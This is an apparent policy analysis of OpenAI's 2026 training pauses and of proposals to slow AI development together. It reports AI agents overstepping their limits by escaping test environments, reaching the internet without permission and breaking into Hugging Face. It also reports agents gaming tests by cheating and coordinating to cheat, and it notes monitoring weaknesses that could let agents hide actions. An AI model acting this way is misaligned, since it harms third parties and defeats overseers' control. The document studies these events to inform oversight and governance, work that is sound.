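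OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to expand outside evaluators' access. In mid-November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but so far it has not.

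Evaluators already inside a company could notice a sign like the one in late May, instead of arriving two weeks after a break-in. They could also test the safeguards in advance. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI now relies on this monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour early, so it is valuable to find its weaknesses before agents do.

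These agreements are still voluntary. Evaluators who see a dangerous test can warn people about it but have no legal power to stop it. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because bank examiners work for a government agency that can give the bank orders.

### Would an earlier stop have been justified?

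On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test were acting outside the test's intended limits, but not what the agents would do next. Stopping one test would have been far less disruptive than stopping research in general, so it did not require very strong evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that stopping the test for a week to investigate would have cost $1 million, that a break-in would do $50 million of damage that no review could undo, and that stopping had an even chance of preventing it. Stopping would then be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in was above 4%. A model with exceptional hacking ability that had already got past some of its restrictions could easily pose a risk that high. The on-call staff's advice was therefore a mistake even without hindsight, although they may not have known about the sighting in May.

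But a pause does little good if people don't understand what they need to fix. If the same week's pause had only a one-in-20 chance of preventing the break-in, the chance of a break-in would have to exceed 40% to justify the pause. In early July, for example, OpenAI stopped a number of tests, repaired the flaw it had found and restarted within days, but the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways out. The agents found another flaw almost at once.

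An unexplained warning can therefore justify stopping work, but the developer should explain the problem as well as fix it before restarting. OpenAI probably could have found an explanation in late June, because its agents' written reasoning was available. Staff who read it would have seen agents discussing how to cheat and asking one another for help. The outside researchers learned a great deal from such records in six days, though their understanding was still incomplete after the first two.

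The best argument against pausing is that agents cheat so often that a developer who paused every time would finish very few tests. This justifies continuing after ordinary cheating, but not after an agent reaches the internet without permission or takes control of a company system. Those incidents should be rare enough to investigate each time. By that standard, OpenAI should have stopped the affected work in late May and again on 27 June.

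OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from its new monitoring. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Like the strong precautionary principle, the rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it applies to one activity at a time. It would have changed the outcome on 27 June only if the alert had counted as that severe, and it would not have covered the sighting in May, which a team made itself without an alert.

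The rule also does not specify when a paused test may restart. Whoever approves the restart should first have to explain in writing why the agents misbehaved and what would prevent them from doing the same thing in another way. Probably nobody at OpenAI could have written that explanation on 7 July.

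## OpenAI's training pauses from August to October 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. The first halt lasted two weeks and had ended by the time OpenAI described it on 18 August. The second began after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, and it ended on 1 October. OpenAI itself decided when each halt began and ended.

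### A break-in and a feared ability

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company slowed down because of the July break-in and a finding about Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the break-in. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the two levels of dangerous ability in OpenAI's rules.

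The break-in had shown that agents could get out of OpenAI's test environments, so stopping to repair those environments was a pause after an incident, like the grounding of the 737 MAX. Slowing Astra's development was a precaution, since Astra had harmed nobody.

The two-week halt probably had little to do with Astra. OpenAI has not published the dates, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) places the halt after the break-in, which the company traced on 20 July to its own agents. If training stopped that week, it had restarted, or was about to, by 7 August.

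OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the journalist Alex Heath a broader explanation. In remarks quoted by thezvi, he said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they acted against their developers' intentions. If he is right, better sandboxes alone would not solve the problem.

### How the threshold worked

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, which contains its thresholds, in December 2023. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity:

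- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, and develop working attacks on them.
- Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met either condition. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, so a rule requiring proof first would have let unprotected work on Astra continue for another 25 days.

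One difficulty was finding a reliable test. Astra got a perfect score on a test of attacking known software flaws, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also saw Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

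Testing for a threshold has two weaknesses. First, Astra already had these abilities when OpenAI tested it, so the test could only prevent later problems. Second, the threshold measured a model's capabilities, but much of the trouble in July came from poor monitoring and from agents' tendency to look for ways to escape. The break-in at Hugging Face did not involve any model that OpenAI had rated Critical, because Astra was the first to receive that rating.

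#### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI promised in its framework to pause development at the Critical level, but paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI kept the promise if safeguards can be judged separately for each activity, but not if all development had to stop until the safeguards as a whole were ready.

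When OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, it also announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, so the confirmation led to no further stop. OpenAI had already spent weeks strengthening the safeguards, so this was reasonable if they were as good as it believed. But OpenAI itself had written the standard, run the tests and judged the result.

OpenAI is now rewriting its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It has good reason to, since the old rules did not prevent the July break-in. But it could also weaken its threshold once keeping to it becomes expensive. SB 53 would require OpenAI to justify that change publicly but would not prevent it.

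OpenAI has also made a more general promise to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. This promise could cover dangers that nobody thought to list, but outsiders would find it hard to prove that OpenAI had broken it.

#### Anthropic's earlier promise

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. It rolled back the promise in February 2026, when it updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It said it did this because the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards.

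That argument is serious for dangers that any developer could cause, such as releasing a model that helps criminals. It is much weaker for the danger that a company's own agents will escape during training, because a halt at OpenAI prevents OpenAI's agents from breaking into other companies, whatever its rivals do.

In August, Anthropic suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training environments after its models had taken unauthorised actions, according to *Axios* (2026), a summary of Axios's reporting by the Azerbaijani agency Report. Anthropic later resumed most of the training with closer monitoring and better isolation. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, incidents led to pauses that no capability threshold had triggered.

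### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI paused different parts of its work for different lengths of time. The pauses mainly targeted reinforcement learning training, because that is when models practise tasks with software tools and may try to cheat or get out of the training environment.

| Work that stopped | Condition for restarting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | None published beforehand | Restarted after two weeks |
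| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Working safeguards and more evidence of alignment, with no stated pass mark | Restarted on 28 August |
| Astra work in environments that were not secure enough | Meeting the new security requirements | Many workloads were still suspended on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | None published | Still on hold on 1 September |
| All training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, in September | Proof that the gap was closed, and further security tests | Restarted on 1 October |

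The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so its delay did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the existing model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company restricted the model's strongest hacking abilities. If the largest run was still going three weeks after the release, the September halt must have interrupted it again.

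### What the first halt cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost" and delays to frontier research, but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, an estimate that excludes lost training time.

OpenAI's automated monitors continually use computing power, roughly 20% as much as the activity they check, though this varies widely. This figure covers running models, which is only part of training.

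If running the model takes 60% of the computing power in a training run, and OpenAI monitors all of it, monitoring would add 12% to the total. Without spare computers, a 100-day run would then take 112 days. Every such run would be delayed by nearly as long as the single two-week halt.

That may still be worthwhile, because a halt offers protection only while it lasts, and monitoring can cover all the training that follows. But monitoring only works if someone stops the run when an alert comes, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires for the most serious alerts.

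### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model was trying to answer a question using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it used a configuration error to reach the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, but it was the first since the company had strengthened its security after July, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

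TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff became confused about whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, the run went on for about two hours too long.

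OpenAI had considered the run safe because it assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would notice if it did. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring raised an alert. But the alert did little good for two and a half hours because OpenAI had no reliable way to stop the run in response to an alert.

OpenAI abandoned training of that model and planned to start a new run. It then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. The wider halt became public hours after OpenAI disclosed, on 25 September, that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI's report of the incident links the halt to the model that reached the internet, although the headline of the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links it to the agents' behaviour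 on federal websites.

The 11 days in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* are the time from the incident to the restart. The wider halt was probably shorter, since OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the affected run. If the halt began on the day it became public, it lasted about six days.

### What OpenAI learned by stopping

During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape, reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before restarting. It reported that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from the monitors.

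OpenAI could probably have learned all this while training continued, because the agents were testing the environments, not the models being trained. The halt freed staff and computers for the search, but its main benefit was that no frontier model was training in those environments while OpenAI looked for the holes.

If OpenAI had one such escape in about six weeks of training after the first halt, and the rate stayed the same, the chance of another during 11 more days would be roughly one in four. A single escape is very weak evidence of a rate, and closing the known gap would have lowered the chance. But agents had already harmed another company in July, so even a considerably smaller chance could justify a delay this short.

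OpenAI also tested its research environments during the first halt, but missed a gap that a model in training exploited within weeks, in September. This supports the argument that some dangers come to light only if the work continues. The later search was still useful, because the agents found further holes while training was stopped. OpenAI could have tried an equally thorough search in August, before restarting its largest run.

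Most of the evidence about the models came from the smaller training runs and behavior tests that OpenAI continued while its largest run was on hold. In one test, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the July hacking test and added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did.

That result is encouraging for Astra, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and one model's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the next will behave. In September, a research model got around its restrictions even though its training already penalised such behaviour. Training was still under way, so the penalty might have worked by the end of the run, but until then only the controls around the model could prevent harm.

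### Who judged that it was safe to restart

The September conditions were better than the August ones because OpenAI published them during the halt, and an outsider with access could have checked that the gap was closed. The requirement for more security testing was looser, because OpenAI did not say what results would be good enough. Every search found new weaknesses, so OpenAI had to decide when to stop looking.

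The public also learned of the decisions too late to question them. OpenAI described the two-week halt after it had ended, and disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. In August, OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the break-in, and Forlini wrote that it was hard to judge whether the new protections were adequate without the details of what had happened.

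The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had earlier tested OpenAI's monitoring and found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI made a similar judgement when it released Astra. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had a separate 8.5% chance of succeeding, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections behind the model's refusals, so the true danger may be much lower. OpenAI alone decided that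 it was low enough to release Astra, though reasonable people could disagree.

In a future halt, OpenAI could let one of its outside evaluators choose some of the security tests and publish the results before training resumes. METR and Redwood's earlier exercise took three weeks, so a full check might have more than doubled the length of the September halt. A check limited to the repairs and the automatic stop would have taken much less time and covered the parts that had just failed.

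After the restart, OpenAI kept one restriction, which is that it now trains frontier models without access to the live internet and gives them stored web pages to practise on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that cutting data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams inside them, and doubted that this was worthwhile for a company acting alone. OpenAI's restriction is narrower than that, and the stored pages allow training to continue under it. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not described what improvements would justify lifting the restriction.

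### Did rivals gain?

Nobody seems to have measured whether competitors caught up. The two halts together lasted at most 25 days. The largest run was delayed longer, perhaps by seven weeks if OpenAI had been ready to train without interruption from 20 July. A competitor a few weeks behind could have caught up in that time, but one six months behind would still have been far behind.

Anthropic, a close competitor, also suspended some of its training in August, and it began limiting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI announced its own restriction. This may have reduced any advantage Anthropic gained from OpenAI's pauses, though there is no similar evidence that other companies slowed down.

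OpenAI's pauses are a poor test of what happens when one company stops and the rest carry on, because they were short, much of its other research continued, and it still launched a new flagship model between them. A company that stopped for a year would lose far more. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed to start building tools for coordinating their pace. In Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argued that keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause".

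## Proposals to slow or halt every laboratory together

OpenAI's two halts were too short to help its rivals much. But a laboratory that stopped for a year would bear all the disadvantages of the delay and reduce the danger only slightly, because a less careful competitor could build the dangerous model anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing the race.

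One proposal is for governments to forbid the most advanced work until it can be done safely. Another is for companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly, to leave more time for safety work. An intermediate scheme, proposed earlier in *Coordinated Pausing*, would have laboratories pause together when tests showed that a model was dangerous.

| | Draft treaty of 2025 | Amodei's pacing plan of 2026 |
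|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Nothing stops completely |
| Who has to agree | The United States and China, then nearly every other country | Each company for outside evaluators, democratic governments for speed limits, and China if possible |
| Who checks | Inspectors who count chips and interview researchers | Evaluators who work inside the companies |
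| Time gained | As long as safety takes, possibly decades | Perhaps a year or two |

### A treaty to halt training and research

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce limits on how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

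| Computing operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 starts to apply. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the treaty would allow. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train another that large.

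Inspectors could enforce this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The coalition would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

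If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper limit, so a small secret cluster would be a poor way to break the ban. But the same cluster would reach the lower limit in about a week, so the rule requiring approval for medium-sized training runs would be much easier to evade.

#### Why the treaty also bans research

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year as researchers find more efficient methods, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. To keep the same degree of control, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three, when inspectors would have to monitor home computers. A single invention can also undo years of control. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, saved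 as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress.

The treaty would therefore forbid research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the inspections. It would allow work on narrower systems, such as self-driving cars.

Research is harder to monitor than chips. The coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers, gather intelligence, and check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument weakens as AI does more of the research, since a secret project would need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

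#### Why not wait and pause later?

Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so a government that plans to stop just in time may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Waiting lets more chips spread around the world, and governments may use the time to build secret data centres.

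They warn that the point about controlling use also applies to any AI that can do much of the work of developing better AI, and this has become more pressing since they wrote. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. Writing code is only part of research, but a treaty that let people use such models freely might already have a large gap in its controls.

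Waiting also has an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about deception or cheating from the weak models of the time, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Both arguments can be right, because a halt is easier to enforce early but researchers can learn more during a later one.

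### From an option to pause to a slower pace

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Amodei was more cautious about regulation that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He explains that Anthropic had at first supported only transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the most important ones. He now wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block unsafe models, much like the FAA's power over aircraft. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but did not want to call for them yet.

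The employees' statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July, also concerned preparation. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to slow AI development deliberately, but they do not ask any company to slow down now. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later.

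Like the shutdown system in SB 1047, ways to verify a slowdown would be worth developing even if they are unlikely to be needed. The employees' request is also much easier for a company to support than an actual slowdown.

By 12 September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his forecast, and no test has measured that danger, but he changed his mind after a real incident.

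His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

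The evaluators come first on the list because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down without a way to check it. But they can't determine how much companies need to slow down. Suppose safety researchers need six months to understand each new generation of models, and companies produce one every three months. If companies promised to produce one every four months instead, evaluators could confirm that they had done so, but the researchers would still fall further behind with each generation.

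Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

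In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. The two families of proposals differ mainly over this belief. An extra year or two is valuable if careful work is enough, but if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, slower progress only delays the catastrophe unless researchers find a solution in the time gained.

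### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Any agreement between rivals depends on each being able to react if the other cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show that the time they have to react shrinks during a pause.

The model has two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work spreading to it. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader could therefore pause for up to a year without falling behind.

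Suppose both countries agree to stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. They keep buying chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so research speed doubles every year. The later the follower starts secretly breaking the agreement, the less time it needs to catch up.

| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up in secret |
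|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

After two years, the leader is exactly as far ahead as before but has less than half as much time to discover the cheating and respond.

#### When is monitoring worth its cost?

To work out when the agreement would fail, Gan assigns each country a value for each outcome. If both countries pause, each gets 2.5; if both race, each gets 1. A country that cheats without being stopped gets 3.2, while the rival that pauses gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both race.

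If monitoring allows a country to discover cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries get a payoff of 1. If the chance of discovery in time is q, cheating yields q × 1 + (1 − q) × 3.2 on average. This is less than the 2.5 from honest cooperation when q is above about 32%.

Suppose inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the victim has w months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32% when m = 0.383/w. If the available time halves, inspectors have to discover cheating at twice the rate to keep the same chance.

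Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Cooperation raises it by 1.5 compared with racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. At that rate, inspectors can deter cheating only if the victim has at least 6.9 months to respond. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

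| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
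| The countries are equal, and only a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

#### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes these dates as boundaries that hold only for the chosen inputs, not as predictions of how long a treaty would last. They are very sensitive to the risk of catastrophe. The basic example uses fairly mild risks. With the higher risks used in the rest of the model, where a full-speed race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be so dangerous that the victim would prefer to keep waiting, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone.

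Just enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive would also leave a country that cheated anyway with a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either country would pay for. This matters if a government cheats because it misjudges the risks or values a lead more than its rivals expect.

The general result is more reliable than the dates, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. The draft treaty would track new chips without stopping their production. Scher and colleagues considered a version that would destroy existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke that treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose a milder version so that people could keep using safe AI. Gan's model suggests that a compromise, letting countries keep their chips but limiting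 how many they add, would delay those dates.

Even a pause that both countries keep may only delay the danger. In the model, a two-year pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, assuming the danger ends everywhere once one country safely develops AI that is better than human scientists in every field. If the other country carries on and finishes its own programme, the chance after the same pause is 79%.

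### What would let the work resume

The draft treaty would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest reaching that point might require years of success in solving safety problems, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global supervision.

Past treaties offer little help in defining precise conditions for ending a pause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified an achievement that would end the agreement. They mostly specify how a country may leave. The omission makes sense for biological weapons, which the signatories never want back, but many supporters of an AI pause eventually want the benefits of advanced AI.

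| Possible restart condition | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody can dispute when it arrives | The work may still be dangerous, and companies can prepare to rush ahead |
| Experts agree that the work is safe | They can consider all the evidence | Governments may weigh the risks differently or distrust the experts |
| A model passes a safety test | Companies know what they have to achieve | The test may miss the danger |
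| No AI incidents for some time | Fairly easy to check | The permitted models may be much safer than the forbidden ones |
| One global project replaces the race | Developers can take their time | It needs unprecedented cooperation |

A system can pass a safety test and then fail when more people try to beat it. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours in total. They often got harmful answers, but no single tester succeeded on all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If laboratories had been allowed to restart once no tester could complete all ten tasks, this system would have met the condition and then failed it in the public challenge.

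#### Why a quiet pause proves little

Finke considers several years without incidents only weak evidence for relaxing the limits, because people use only the permitted models during a pause and more capable ones might not be as safe.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is dangerous. Suppose also that the models permitted during a pause have a 10% chance of causing a serious incident if the next generation is dangerous, perhaps because they have a mild form of the same fault, and a 5% chance if it isn't. After a pause with no incident, the chance that the next generation is dangerous would fall only from 20% to about 19%.

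An incident would be more informative because it would raise the chance to about 33%. But Finke points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident deliberately. Investigators would have to establish whether the model or its user was at fault before treating the incident as a reason to wait.

#### A five-year agreement

Finke recommends a pause of five years, during which a new international organisation would propose restart conditions. If the countries could not agree on them by the end, they could extend the pause by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

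This is more realistic than writing detailed conditions before anyone knows what safety will require. But a country that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Keeping the existing limits in force until the countries agreed on a replacement would be safer, though fewer countries might then sign. Five years is also more than three times the length of the pause in Gan's basic example, so the countries would probably need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

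### Surveillance, self-interest and competition law

An agreement strict enough to work could also help a government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the power to track researchers and inspect computers. They reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. To protect against abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries.

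Their reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Others would see surveillance with no benefit. The objection is also stronger against the research ban, which restricts what individual scientists may study and publish, than against the chip limits, where inspections mostly affect the owners of large data centres. Embedded evaluators need far less authority, since they work in a few companies that have agreed to admit them.

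Critics have also questioned the companies' motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists complaints that the companies were trying to use the July statement to shape regulation in their favour, and that they were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his September essay, and that some readers took the essay for marketing.

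Competitive pressure makes it hard for a company to simply stop, but a coordinated slowdown would also suit whoever was ahead when it began. Amodei presents it as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. A good test of a company's sincerity is whether it accepts limits that put it at a disadvantage before its rivals accept them. Anthropic has done this by accepting embedded evaluators, which exposes its mistakes to outsiders. Amodei writes that it has also taken first steps towards following the rest of his framework voluntarily and hopes to formalise them.

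Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Rival companies generally may not agree to limit what they sell, because customers would then have less choice and might pay more. An agreement between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models could be seen as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" without government support. A government could solve this by imposing the same limit on every company, or by approving a narrow agreement and supervising it. Companies can admit evaluators without any agreement with their rivals, which may be one reason that step has progressed fastest.

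### China and the benefits that would come late

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause limited to American companies would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Amodei proposes to preserve the American lead while negotiating. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and strengthening protection against model theft.

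In Gan's model, such measures have two opposing effects on a pause. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, which gives the leader longer to detect cheating. But a follower that expects to do badly in a race also expects to have less influence after a pause that keeps it behind, so it gains less from cooperating. If the leader would win 60% of the control over AI in a race instead of 50%, the agreement holds for 2.9 months instead of 18.9. Chip restrictions could therefore make a pause safer for the United States but give China less reason to keep to it.

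Chinese reactions to the September essay suggest this difficulty is real. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. China would probably want something in return for accepting second place, such as access to chips for permitted uses, which Scher and colleagues suggest offering to countries that join.

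The other large drawback is delay to the benefits of AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 62 million people die each year, based on Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day. If AI could have prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay in AI progress would lead to about 620,000 needless deaths. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than 0.008 percentage points.

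That favours a short delay even on a modest view of the danger. A 20-year halt is harder to justify. If AI could have prevented every one of those deaths, the most extreme assumption, the halt would have to lower the risk by about 15 percentage points. This calculation counts deaths rather than years of life lost, but it shows why someone could reasonably support Amodei's extra year or two and reject the draft treaty.

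About 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios, so a sudden halt could also do widespread damage to savings. A gradual slowdown that companies announced well in advance would probably do less.

### What governments have agreed to

No government appears to have required the leading laboratories to slow down together. On 3 September, state legislators who had sponsored frontier AI laws called recent attacks by AI agents a "warning shot" and urged the laboratories to pace development together (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The statement has no legal force. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal later that month, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

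The White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't limit either country's research, but it could be an early step toward the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. They suggest reaching the treaty in stages, starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control:

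- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour it did not intend, such as hacking.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
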